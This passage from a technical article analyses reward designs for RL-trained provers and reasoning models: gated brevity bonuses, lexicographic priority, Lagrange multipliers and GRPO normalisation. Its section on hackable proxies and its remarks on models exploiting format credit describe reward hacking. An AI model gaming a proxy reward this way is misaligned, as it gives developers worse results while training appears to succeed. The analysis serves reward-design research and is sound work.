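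*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in rewards that give a wrong answer some credit for correct formatting. Models tend to exploit this credit on hard problems, where they rarely find the correct answer but can easily get the formatting right.

The argument for the gated bound extends to any reward that gives 0 for failure and an amount between a floor and a ceiling for a verified proof. The success rate at the optimum is then at least p* times floor/ceiling. For a gated penalty of weight α, floor/ceiling is 1 − α. For the discount 0.99ᵀ, with proofs between 20 and 200 tokens long, the ratio is 0.16. The reward V·b has a floor of 0, so the bound gives no guarantee.

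These are worst cases. At β = 0.5, the gated optimum keeps at least 67% of the best success rate, but this minimum rises to 1.3/1.5, or 87%, if the most successful policy already has an average score of 0.6. But training may not reach the optimum, and a KL penalty moves the optimum itself. A policy whose gated reward is within ε of the maximum has a success rate of at least (p* − ε)/(1 + β). For a theorem with p* = 0.02, a shortfall of 0.02 reduces this bound to zero, as it would under the binary reward.

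### One model, many theorems

Developers train one model on many theorems and average the rewards, so a model can give up one theorem to write shorter proofs of others. Suppose β = 0.2 and there are ten theorems. One setting of the weights proves nine of them with a brevity score of 1 and never proves the tenth. Another setting proves all ten with a score of 0. Their total rewards are

- nine short proofs: 9 × 1.2 = 10.8
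- ten long proofs: 10 × 1 = 10.

The first setting earns more reward, so the tenth theorem goes unproved. A model that could prove nine theorems briefly and the tenth at length would earn even more, 11.8, so the bonus causes this loss only when the same weights cannot do both.

The bound from the previous section still holds for the average success rate. Here it guarantees at least 10/1.2, or about 8.3, expected successes, but it guarantees nothing for any particular theorem. This matters for pass@N because extra attempts are useless on a theorem whose success rate has fallen to 0. If the success rate on all ten theorems instead fell from 1 to 0.9, a user could still prove nearly all of them with a few attempts each.

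The model is most at risk of losing its ability to prove hard theorems, because they contribute so little to the total reward. At β = 0.2, a theorem that the model proves 2% of the time adds at most 0.02 × 1.2 = 0.024. Raising the brevity score of one reliably proved easy theorem from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.04. Shortening one easy proof can therefore increase the total reward more than preserving the model's ability to prove the hard theorem.

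Lowering β makes such trades less attractive but does not rule them out. In the ten-theorem example, the policy that proves every theorem earns more reward once β falls below 1/9. But with 1,000 theorems, giving up one to earn the full bonus on the other 999 increases the reward whenever β exceeds 1/999, or about 0.001.

### The gated bonus as a hackable proxy

Reward hacking means raising a stand-in reward, or proxy, in a way that harms the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined it formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in strictly opposite orders. If the success rate is the true objective and the gated bonus is the proxy, they are hackable because they rank the policies with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 in opposite orders.

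Their main theorem shows how hard it is to avoid such reversals. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, that every state is reachable, and that the set of policies contains an open set. The last condition means, roughly, that every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities of some policy in the set gives another policy in the set. Under these assumptions, if two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant across the set, they must rank all the policies identically.

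The gated bonus gives different scores to some policies that succeed equally often, so it does not rank policies the same way as the binary reward. When the theorem applies, the two rewards are therefore hackable as a pair for every positive β.

The reversal can start from a tie in success rate. If two policies both have a success rate of 0.6, one with m = 1 and the other with m = 0, they earn 0.9 and 0.6 at β = 0.5. If the first policy's success rate then falls to 0.59 and its average score stays the same, it still earns more (0.885), although it is now the less successful policy. With a smaller β, a small enough drop in success rate produces the same reversal. Strict priority avoids this by comparing success rates before scores, but Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) note in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a single reward number generally cannot express such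 an ordering straightforwardly.

The theorem still applies when the model is limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain open sets. A forum post about the paper, *Defining and characterising reward hacking*, says the same of the set of all policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. Keeping a model near its starting point therefore does not by itself make the gated bonus unhackable.

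The definition of a hackable reward is strict, however. The unrestricted model discussed earlier has a hackable reward, yet its optimal policies write only verified proofs. The misranked pairs consist of suboptimal policies, and training may never require a choice between them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking.

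The theorem also doesn't strictly cover a real language model. There are vastly more possible texts than weights, so a network cannot adjust every next-token probability independently, and the set of policies it can represent probably contains no open set. The tie argument rests on a much weaker assumption, that training can make the network slightly less successful without changing its proofs' scores much.

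Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, every reward has some unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this result also requires that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, not all lie on one line. They do lie on one line if, for example, every policy chooses between the same two proof strategies at the start and the policies differ only in the odds of choosing each. Any two non-constant rewards then put every pair of policies in the same order or every pair in the opposite order. For any finite set of policies, a small enough β keeps the gated bonus from reversing any pair.

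A weaker definition of hacking, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes to Laidlaw and colleagues, fits the practical worry better. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if its optimal policy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. The gated bonus always has this correlation when the reference model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. By the bound above, it is unhackable in this sense if the best attainable success rate is at least 1 + β times the reference model's.

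Suppose the reference model proves a theorem 1% of the time and the best attainable rate is 2%. With β = 0.1, the gated optimum proves the theorem at least 1.8% of the time, which is better than the reference model, while the ungated optimum may never prove it.

### Arora and Zanette's accuracy guarantee

Arora and Zanette prove that their length penalty, which applies only to correct answers, leaves accuracy at 100% at the optimum. They assume that every problem has at least one correct response (the coverage assumption) and that the model's parameters can be set to produce any chosen distribution over responses to every problem (the tabular assumption).

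Their proof is the rescaling argument for an unrestricted model. Moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones raises the reward, because every correct answer has a positive reward when α < 1.

The result depends mainly on the tabular assumption. Without coverage, no policy could reach 100% accuracy, but the optimal policy would still answer correctly wherever a correct answer existed. That may not hold without the tabular assumption, because a policy may have to accept a lower success rate on one problem to shorten its answers to that problem or to others. Arora and Zanette justify the assumption by the expressive power of neural networks. If it fails, the floor-to-ceiling bound still guarantees 1 − α times the best attainable accuracy.

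The proposition also treats the penalty as a fixed function of length, whereas the experiments measure length against the mean and standard deviation of the model's own correct answers. The accuracy argument still holds, because removing wrong answers does not change either statistic. The preference for brevity is less certain, because if a model halves the length of every correct answer, the mean and standard deviation halve too, and every answer gets the same penalty as before. Training still favours the shorter answers within each group, but the model's average reward does not rise just because all its answers have become shorter.

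Arora and Zanette trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table gives test results for the larger one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. MATH500 and AIME 2024 contain competition problems. Lengths are average tokens per response.

| Penalty weight α | GSM8K length | GSM8K accuracy | MATH500 length | MATH500 accuracy | AIME 2024 length | AIME 2024 accuracy |
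|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,626 | 92.6% | 4,044 | 93.3% | 13,173 | 55.7% |
| 0 | 1,346 | 93.6% | 3,340 | 92.7% | 11,725 | 53.7% |
| 0.05 | 943 | 92.7% | 3,259 | 92.3% | 10,768 | 56.0% |
| 0.1 | 813 | 91.7% | 2,824 | 92.1% | 10,893 | 51.3% |
| 0.2 | 249 | 88.9% | 1,978 | 88.3% | 9,209 | 53.3% |
| 0.4 | 106 | 82.3% | 1,719 | 83.3% | 9,832 | 51.3% |

The fairest comparison is with α = 0, since training shortened the answers even without a penalty. At α = 0.1, accuracy was 1.9 points lower on GSM8K and 0.6 points lower on MATH500. At α = 0.4, it was 11.3 and 9.4 points lower. The smaller model's accuracy fell even further at α = 0.4, from 85.8% to 68.9% on GSM8K and from 85.3% to 73.0% on MATH500. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

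The worst-case bound allows far larger losses. If 92.7% were the best attainable accuracy on MATH500, the accuracy of the optimal policy at α = 0.4 could in principle fall to 56%.

Arora and Zanette suggest that α = 0.4 shortened the answers too quickly for the model to adapt. The moving length scale supports this explanation, because shortening all the answers does not reduce the average penalty. The model therefore gained little or no reward in return for its lost accuracy. The drop in accuracy probably came from the training process, and a less accurate policy need not have been optimal. The training algorithm also mattered. Accuracy fell sharply when Arora and Zanette divided advantages by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, so they left that step out of their main runs.

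## Putting success strictly first

Under a gated bonus, shorter proofs can make up for lost ones. Strict priority, also called lexicographic priority, forbids that exchange. It ranks policies by their success rate p and uses m, the average score of their verified proofs, only to break exact ties. Policy 1 ranks above policy 2 if

p₁ > p₂, or p₁ = p₂ and m₁ > m₂.

A policy with p = 0.60 and m = 0 therefore ranks above one with p = 0.59 and m = 1. The gated bonus with β = 0.5 reverses this order.

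### Ranking policies instead of proofs

The gate already puts success first for individual attempts, because every verified proof earns more than every failed attempt. Some methods for shortening a model's reasoning are designed to do the same. *HAPO* (2025), for example, requires any correct response to earn strictly more than any incorrect one, regardless of length.

Training loses that priority when it averages the rewards over many attempts. Strict priority ranks whole policies by success rate first, so a higher average score can never make up for a lower success rate.

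### Why no single number can express the order

Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent an order of this kind when the first criterion varies continuously. Suppose a function U assigned every policy a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked policies. For each success rate between 0 and 1, take two policies with that success rate, one with m = 0 and one with m = 1. U must assign the second a higher number, so the two numbers are the endpoints of an interval.

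Intervals for different success rates cannot overlap, because even the low-scoring policy at p = 0.60 ranks above the high-scoring one at p = 0.59. Each interval therefore contains a fraction that no other interval contains, which requires at least as many fractions as success rates. But a success rate can be any number between 0 and 1, and those numbers cannot all be listed one after another, as fractions can. There are too few fractions, so U cannot exist.

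*On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) generalizes the argument. The general version mainly requires uncountably many values of the first criterion, each shared by options that differ on the second. A prover meets this condition if training can vary its success rate continuously and its proofs can be longer or shorter at each rate.

The result covers every function of the policy, including every expected reward, but for expected rewards there is also a more direct explanation. Strict priority violates continuity, one of the four axioms about preferences from which expected utility theory derives a single number. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some random mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. Let A be always writing the 20-token proof, B always writing the 200-token proof, and C always failing. Under the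 gated bonus, the mixture that writes the short proof about 69% of the time is as good as B, since 0.69 × 1.45 ≈ 1. Under strict priority, no mixture is as good as B, because any mixture that sometimes fails ranks below B, and the only one that never fails is A itself, which ranks above B.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) build on Hausner's theorem that preferences satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms other than continuity correspond to lists of numbers compared from first to last. They prove that two numbers are enough when one outcome is infinitely bad and preferences among the rest are continuous. For a prover, a failure would earn (−1, 0) and a verified proof (0, b), where b is the bonus for length, style and efficiency. If the prover succeeds with probability p and its verified proofs have mean bonus m, its average reward is (p − 1, pm).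 Comparing these averages in order gives success strict priority, because the bonus matters only when two provers have the same p.

No single reward for each step can express strict priority, except in degenerate cases such as two rewards that already rank all policies identically. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that if a single reward for each step expresses a combined order over policies, then some fixed weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Outside the degenerate cases, no weighted sum expresses strict priority. Making one chosen policy optimal is far easier, and they show that some reward does so for any deterministic policy whose choices depend only on the current state. But the designer would have to know that policy already. Training also tends to stop at an imperfect policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters.

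### When a small weight is enough

If training can choose only from a finite list of policies, a small enough bonus does select the right one. The limit on β from the previous section allows for the least favourable case, a top policy with m = 0 and a runner-up with m = 1. With p₂ for the second-best success rate, it is

β < (p* − p₂)/p₂.

For success rates of 0.60 and 0.59, the limit on the bonus is 0.01/0.59, or about 0.017. A bonus below this limit cannot raise the less successful policy's score above the other's, but it still separates policies that tie at 0.60.

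This protects only the top of the ranking. If the list also contains policies with success rates of 0.300 and 0.299, β must be below about 0.0033 to keep those in order too. The designer also has to know the gap between success rates. Sampling takes about 19,000 attempts with each policy to make the gap between 0.60 and 0.59 equal to two standard errors.

When there is no gap to stay below, every positive β usually costs some success, but the loss shrinks roughly with β². To see why, start from the weights with the highest success rate and move a distance t in some direction. The success rate is at its peak, so its slope is zero and it falls only with the square of t. The average of V·b, written s, generally has some slope g there:

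- p ≈ p* − ½ht², where h measures how sharply the peak curves
- s ≈ s* + gt, where s* is the value of s at the peak.

The expected gated reward, p + βs, is highest at t = βg/h. At that point the success rate has fallen by β²g²/(2h), while s has risen by βg²/h. The drop in the success rate is therefore β/2 times the gain in s, and halving β cuts the drop to a quarter. The same calculation holds for many weights, with a matrix of second derivatives in place of h.

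In the earlier example, raising the average score to t lowered the success rate to 0.6 − t². The exact optimum behaves as the approximation predicts.

| Bonus weight β | Average score at the optimum | Success rate lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.0009 |
| 0.2 | 0.059 | 0.0035 |
| 0.5 | 0.136 | 0.0185 |

The argument holds only locally. If the success rate has another peak at 0.59, where the proofs are much better, the optimum can jump there once β exceeds 0.017, and the success rate suddenly drops by 0.01. The worst-case bound from the previous section still limits such jumps.

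Strict priority would choose t = 0 in this example and ignore the score, because no other policy matches its success rate. Exact ties are rare in practice, so usable versions of strict priority allow some slack ε and choose the highest-scoring policy whose success rate is at least p* − ε. A slack of 0.01 permits t = 0.1 here, the same policy that a gated bonus with β ≈ 0.35 would select. The two methods can thus select the same policy, but slack lets the designer state directly how far the success rate may fall in exchange for a higher score.

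### Algorithms that learn with priorities

In their work on lexicographic reinforcement learning, Skalse and colleagues give one algorithm based on estimated values and another that adjusts the policy directly. The value-based algorithm suits a prover that writes one tactic at a time. For each tactic in each proof state it stores two estimates, the chance of eventually completing the proof and the expected score. It then repeats these steps:

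1. Keep the tactics whose estimated chance of success is within a small tolerance of the best.
2. Among those, choose a tactic whose expected score is within the tolerance of the best. Occasionally choose at random instead, to explore.
3. Observe the result and update both estimates. The score estimate assumes that the next tactic will also pass the success test.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under certain conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the rewards must be bounded. Either the discount factors must be below 1 or every policy must eventually stop, which a token limit ensures. The learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace, and the algorithm must keep trying every action in every state. The tolerance must be smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions in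 a state.

Nobody knows that smallest difference in advance. The condition presumably refers to the smallest non-zero difference, because read literally it would exclude exact ties, which is when the second reward matters. With a larger tolerance, losses add up over successive steps, but the shortfall in the first reward is guaranteed to be at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, or 100 times the tolerance when γ = 0.99. There are also far too many possible partial proofs for a language model to try each one repeatedly.

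The policy-based algorithm avoids the table. It raises the success rate until that settles at some value k, then raises the score subject to the constraint p ≥ k − ε. To enforce the constraint it uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, an adjustable weight on success. With s again the average of V·b, it maximizes

s + λ(p − k + ε).

λ rises when success is below k − ε and falls when success is above that level, but never goes below 0. The algorithm runs both stages at once and updates more slowly for the score than for success.

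For a prover, s + λp is the average of V(b + λ), which equals λ times the average of V(1 + b/λ), so at any moment the model trains on a gated bonus with β = 1/λ. If λ rises from 2 to 10 because success has dropped, β shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. The algorithm avoids the impossibility result by changing the reward during training.

If a method finds a local optimum for one reward, its lexicographic version finds a local lexicographic optimum, provided the policy is smooth and the learning rates shrink at sufficiently different speeds. For a version based on PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, the convergence guarantee is global but assumes two-layer networks, and the remaining slack vanishes only as their width goes to infinity. These results describe only where training ends, so success can still drop during training.

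Skalse and colleagues tested the algorithms on small control tasks where safety came first. In one grid world, the value-based version was the safest method but earned no reward. In a traffic task, no method avoided collisions better than a random driver, and the lexicographic algorithms improved the lower-priority reward instead. The same could happen with a theorem the model cannot prove. Every policy ties at p = 0, so an ungated brevity score would teach the model to write short failed proofs. Strict priority therefore still needs the gate, which sets the score to 0 when there is no proof.

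### Why slack breaks value-based methods

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study a relaxed ordering of objectives in which the top objective stops mattering once it reaches a threshold. Value-based methods usually rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With thresholds or slack, the action the policy should take next is not always the one with the highest value, so the equation fails.

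The paper's example is a small maze in which the top priority is to reach a goal and the next is to avoid penalty squares. The direct route takes two steps and crosses a penalty square, while a clean detour takes four. If the goal is worth 1 and γ = 0.9, the first step of the direct route is worth 0.9 and the first step of the detour 0.729, so the slack must be at least 0.171 to permit the detour. But beside the goal, stepping onto it is worth 1 and waiting a turn is worth 0.9, so any slack above 0.1 lets the agent wait there forever. No single slack permits the detour and prevents the waiting unless γ is below about 0.62.

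A prover that allows slack for readability could get stuck in a similar way, adding harmless tactics without closing the goal. Brevity is a safer second objective because it encourages the model to finish.

The slack causes the fault. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under the exact lexicographic order, always choosing the action with the best values remains optimal in finite problems if the discount factors are below 1. For a prover, however, that condition makes the top objective discounted success, which already favours quick proofs over reliable ones.

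Tercan and Prabhu's remedy works on gradients, the directions in weight space that raise each objective fastest. Training follows the success gradient whenever the success rate is below its threshold. Otherwise it follows the score gradient, turned just far enough that its angle to the success gradient is at most 90° − Δ. Suppose the success gradient is (1, 0) and the score gradient is (−1, 1), so that following the score gradient would reduce success. With Δ = 0 the adjusted direction is (0, 1), which leaves success unchanged for an infinitely small step. Real steps are finite and can still reduce success where its surface is curved. With Δ = 10° the direction becomes roughly (0.14, 0.80), which also raises success slightly.

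In maze experiments where a two-layer network was trained to put avoiding penalties first, 7 of 10 runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When reaching the goal came first, as proving the theorem would for a prover, 4 of 10 runs did. Tercan and Prabhu suspect that the method is sensitive to noisy gradient estimates, which is a serious concern for provers because their gradients come from small groups of attempts. A language model would also need a separate gradient for each objective at every update.

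### Constraints with an adjustable multiplier

Recent work on language models uses the adjustable multiplier, often to enforce a limit on length. *LACONIC* (2026) maximizes the task reward subject to a limit on the average number of tokens per response. This puts length ahead of correctness, because the model has to give up correct answers to meet a tight limit. *Leash* (2025) also controls length with a multiplier, and it cut tokens by about 60% on average while preserving accuracy.

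An adjustable weight still improves on a fixed one. According to *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025), a large fixed length penalty can make a model collapse into short, wrong answers, and a small one may hardly shorten anything. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how Su and Cardie instead adjust the penalty during training according to the model's accuracy.

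Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, minimize the token budget for each question while keeping the success rate at or above a threshold, which they set to 80%. A continuously adjusted Lagrange multiplier would need careful tuning, so they choose between two budget updates instead. If the previous round's attempts at a question met that threshold, its budget shrinks. Otherwise the budget returns to the maximum of 16,000 tokens. In their main experiment, each cut equals the gap between the lengths of the longest correct response and the median one. Generation stops when the budget runs out, so a response that needed more tokens counts as a failure.

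They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 12,000 mathematics problems. Across five benchmarks, its average response fell from 10,280 to 3,537 tokens and its average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2%, though accuracy on one benchmark fell from 26.0% to 24.2%. Their main comparison includes no run with the same training and an unlimited budget, so reinforcement learning itself may account for the gain in accuracy. Later in training, accuracy and length began to fall together, which suggests that the model had run out of text it could cut without losing accuracy.

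A constraint differs from strict priority whenever C is below the best attainable success rate. If C is 0.8, a model that always proves a theorem may drop to 80% without triggering a correction. A theorem with a 2% success rate keeps its full budget, which protects rare proofs but never shortens them. The constraint can even favour deliberately using a less reliable method. Suppose one method always works and scores 0, while another works 60% of the time and scores 1. The best policy with a success rate of at least 0.8 uses each method half the time, whereas strict priority always uses the reliable one. Setting C to the best attainable rate would remove the difference, but designers rarely know that rate.

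The success rate is also hard to measure accurately. Gao and colleagues sample eight responses per question, so a question passes the 80% test only with seven or eight correct answers. A question whose true success rate is 70% still passes about a quarter of the time and has its budget cut. Pooling many theorems would reduce this noise, but the average could then stay above C even if the model stopped proving the hardest theorems.

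### Shortening after the proof exists

A separate shortening stage protects success more firmly. The designer trains the prover on the binary reward alone. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, a second model tries to shorten it. The system returns the rewrite if it is shorter and passes the same checks, and otherwise returns the original. Gu and colleagues trained such a shortening model for Lean.

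With the original proof as a fallback, every attempt that succeeded before shortening still succeeds afterwards, so the prover's success rate and pass@N on each theorem stay the same. No proof gets longer either. This holds however poor the shortening model is, and it requires no assumption about β, the shape of the success rate or whether training found an optimum. Strict priority means maximizing success first and then improving the score without reducing success. Here the prover is used for the first step and the shortening model for the second.

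The arrangement requires extra training and extra computation for each proof. If a team offsets this by cutting attempts per theorem from 100 to 80, its chance of proving a theorem with a 1% chance of success per attempt falls from 63% to 55%. The prover still has to write the long proof first, so the arrangement doesn't help with theorems whose proofs exceed the prover's token limit. Because a rewrite starts from the proof the prover found, it may miss a short proof that takes a quite different approach.

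The guarantee also holds only for a fixed prover. If developers train the next prover on the shortened proofs, its success rate can go up or down, and the old proofs can't serve as a fallback for theorems that nobody has proved yet.

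## What group-normalised training does to a gated bonus

If a designer adds the bonus to the prover's own reward instead of shortening proofs afterwards, its effect depends on how the training algorithm uses that reward. GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group, so under a binary reward, every verified proof in a group that also contains failures gets a positive advantage. Once verified proofs can earn different amounts, some of them may not get a positive advantage.

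### Verified proofs with negative advantages

Let q be the share of a group's attempts that succeed, and m the average score of those verified proofs. Failures earn 0, so the group's mean reward is q(1 + βm). A verified proof with b = 0 earns 1, and its advantage is negative when

q(1 + βm) > 1, or q > 1/(1 + βm).

With m = 0.5, the threshold is 0.67 for β = 1 and 0.95 for β = 0.1. In a group of 8, six successes are enough to cross the first threshold, but all eight are needed to cross the second.

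The table shows the advantages in groups of 8 where half of the verified proofs are short (b = 1) and half are long (b = 0).

| Verified attempts | β = 1, long | β = 1, short | β = 0.1, long | β = 0.1, short | β = 0.01, long | β = 0.01, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | +0.90 | +2.33 | +1.62 | +1.84 | +1.72 | +1.74 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.30 | +1.51 | +0.90 | +1.09 | +0.99 | +1.01 |
| 6 of 8 | −0.16 | +1.12 | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.57 | +0.59 |
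| 8 of 8 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |

At β = 1 with six successes, training pushes against the long proofs, though much less than against the failures, which get −1.44.

A small enough β prevents this in any group that contains a failure. In the worst case, a group of G attempts has one failure, one verified proof with b = 0 and G − 2 proofs with b = 1. The mean then exceeds 1 only if β is above 1/(G − 2), which is about 0.17 for groups of 8 and 0.03 for groups of 32.

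When every attempt succeeds and the scores differ, any positive β gives some verified proof a negative advantage, because advantages within a group sum to zero. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) concludes that requiring a positive advantage for every correct answer is too strict, and chooses its penalty weight so that a correct answer of average length has an advantage of at least zero. The gated bonus meets the equivalent condition for every β, because a verified proof with the average score earns 1 + βm, which is never less than the group's mean reward, q(1 + βm).

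### How β cancels when every attempt succeeds

The last row of the table is the same for all three weights. When all the attempts succeed, the rewards are 1 + βb, their mean is 1 + βm and their standard deviation is β times the standard deviation of the scores. The advantage is therefore

β(b − m) / (β · sd(b)) = (b − m) / sd(b),

which does not contain β.

A group might contain eight verified proofs, a short one with b = 0.9 and seven others with b = 0. The short proof's reward is 1.9 at β = 1 and 1.009 at β = 0.01, while the others each get 1. At both values of β, the short proof has an advantage of +2.65 and the others each have −0.38. One verified proof and seven failures would get the same advantages under the binary reward.

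*APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives this cancellation for a gated penalty on the repeated checking that models often do after reaching an answer. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this rarely restores the effect of β. In the example with β = 0.01, a constant of 0.0001 reduces the advantages by only about 3%.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two attempts per group, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward difference. A proof that is one token shorter gets +1 and the other gets −1. The problem is that advantages don't shrink as the lengths in a group converge, so a difference of a token or two counts as much as a large saving. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that they grow without limit, but this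 cannot be right, because its own formula for two attempts gives a size of exactly 1, and in a group of G no advantage can exceed √(G − 1).

Dividing by the standard deviation does no such damage under the binary reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that a group's update has a coefficient of √(q(1 − q)), where q is the group's success rate. The coefficient is largest when half the attempts succeed and 0 when all succeed or all fail. Any bonus that differs between verified proofs, however small, gives a full-size update to groups in which every proof is verified. Four short and four long verified proofs produce as large a coefficient as four verified proofs and four failures.

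This undermines the earlier argument that a small β can reduce success only slightly. Suppose the model proves one theorem half the time and always proves a second, on which its scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. For the first, GRPO divides by about 0.5, which doubles the weight on success. For the second, it gives the score a weight of about 3.3 (1/0.3). A drop of 0.1 in the success rate on the first theorem then counts as a loss of 0.2, and a rise of 0.06 in the average score on the second offsets it. With β = 0.01 and no scaling, the score would have to rise by about 10, which is impossible because scores stop at 1. A bonus intended as a tie-breaker can therefore lower the success rate on harder theorems.

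Dividing by the standard deviation can also change where training ends up. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculated this effect with a bonus for diverse answers. In one setting, the probability of the best answer settled at 0.875 without the division and at 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division ended at 0.695.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, as Gu and colleagues did when training their proof-shortening model. The advantage in an all-verified group is then β(b − m), so a weight of 0.01 makes it a hundredth as large as a weight of 1 does. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps the division but normalises the success reward and the bonus separately.

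### Filtering before or after adding the bonus

Groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail are common. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of problems in one set and 27.1% in the other produced both right and wrong answers. The other groups provide no training signal under the binary reward, so many designers, including He and colleagues, leave them out of the update.

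With a bonus, it matters whether groups are filtered before or after the bonus is added. A filter based on V drops every all-verified group, which removes the cases where β cancels. A filter that drops groups with equal total rewards, bonus included, keeps all-verified groups whenever their scores differ. Two training programs with the same β can therefore put very different pressure on proof length. With a gated bonus, both filters drop all-failed groups, because every reward in them is 0. With an ungated bonus, all-failed groups would pass the second filter if their scores differed, and GRPO would train the model at full strength to write short failed proofs.

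Chang and colleagues chose DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains only on groups with both correct and incorrect answers, partly to keep β under control. They found that β still mattered in ordinary GRPO, presumably through the mixed groups. The lighter of two penalties gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length. DAPO needed only 50 steps to reach the accuracy that GRPO reached in 250, but Chang and colleagues attribute this to DAPO's separate penalty for overlong responses, so it is weak evidence about the effect of filtering for mixed groups.

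Filtering on V removes the theorems on which the model can most safely learn brevity. Mu and colleagues instead added a length reward only on problems that the model usually or always solved. With responses limited to 8,192 tokens in training, average response length fell by 26% with the length reward and 6% without it. With a 4,096-token limit, the reductions were 20% and 8%, and average accuracy was 60.8% with the reward and 62.6% without it. They picked the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those whose validation accuracy had dropped by at most one point, so part of the preserved accuracy comes from that choice. Still, the easy groups are evidently useful for teaching brevity. A designer who leaves out the division by the standard deviation can keep these groups and use β to set the pressure towards shorter proofs.

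### Two explanations for lost accuracy

In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of accuracy under length penalties to negative advantages. In their example, a model writes three correct answers of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens and three wrong ones. The penalty reduces the correct answers' rewards to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20. The group's mean is about 0.25, so the penalty lowers the longest correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17.

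The example uses Arora and Zanette's formula, which requires α below 1 but gives these rewards only when α = 1. At α = 0.2, the largest value in Li and colleagues' stated tuning range for this method, the same answer gets +0.86. They also give a case with α = 0.4, eight correct answers and two wrong ones, in which one correct answer of 6,400 tokens gets −0.02 and each wrong answer gets −0.72. For another published reward, their figures are −3.2 for that correct answer and −0.1 and 0 for the two wrong ones. That reward breaks the floor condition, so it would cause trouble however advantages are computed.

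DRPO addresses this by comparing correct answers only with each other. Each gets a weight proportional to exp((1 − length/C)/λ), where C is the maximum length and λ controls how strongly the method favours short answers. The weights are scaled to average 1. With C = 8,000 and λ = 0.1, the three correct answers get about 1.86, 0.99 and 0.15, so even the longest keeps a positive weight. A separate term penalises wrong answers regardless of length.

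On a 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO cut the average response from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.6%. Arora and Zanette's reward cut it from 2,975 to 1,841 tokens and lowered accuracy by 7.1%. Each comparison is with the same method without a length reward. These results are good evidence for DRPO as a whole but weaker evidence for the explanation, because DRPO also uses a different loss, replaces clipping with a limit on KL divergence and measures length on a fixed scale.

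Peng and colleagues offer a related explanation based on the gated penalty 1 − γ · length. If n of G answers are correct and their average length is L, a correct answer's advantage before division by the standard deviation is

(1 − n/G) − γ(length − (n/G)L).

They object that GRPO compares a correct answer's length with (n/G)L instead of the average correct length, L, because wrong answers lower the average. For example, suppose 4 of 8 answers are correct, L = 3,000 tokens and γ = 0.0001. A correct answer of 7,000 tokens then gets 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05, whereas comparing it with L would give 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.10.

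Their method, DDCA, computes an accuracy advantage over the whole group and a length advantage over the correct answers only. It multiplies the length advantage by the share of correct answers, so the pressure to be brief is weak on hard problems. Neither calculation divides rewards by their standard deviation. If every answer is correct, the accuracy advantage is zero, but the longer answers still get negative advantages.

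The table compares DDCA with training for accuracy alone and training with a linear length penalty under GRPO. The averages cover GSM8K and three sets of competition problems.

| Starting model | Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | None | 81.2% | 1,683 | 65.0% | 6,612 |
| | Accuracy only | 85.1% | 1,921 | 68.1% | 6,061 |
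| | Linear penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 64.6% | 4,747 |
| | DDCA | 85.0% | 1,211 | 68.5% | 4,908 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | None | 86.9% | 1,700 | 72.5% | 4,522 |
| | Accuracy only | 87.2% | 1,424 | 72.5% | 4,182 |
| | Linear penalty | 77.2% | 224 | 68.3% | 2,981 |
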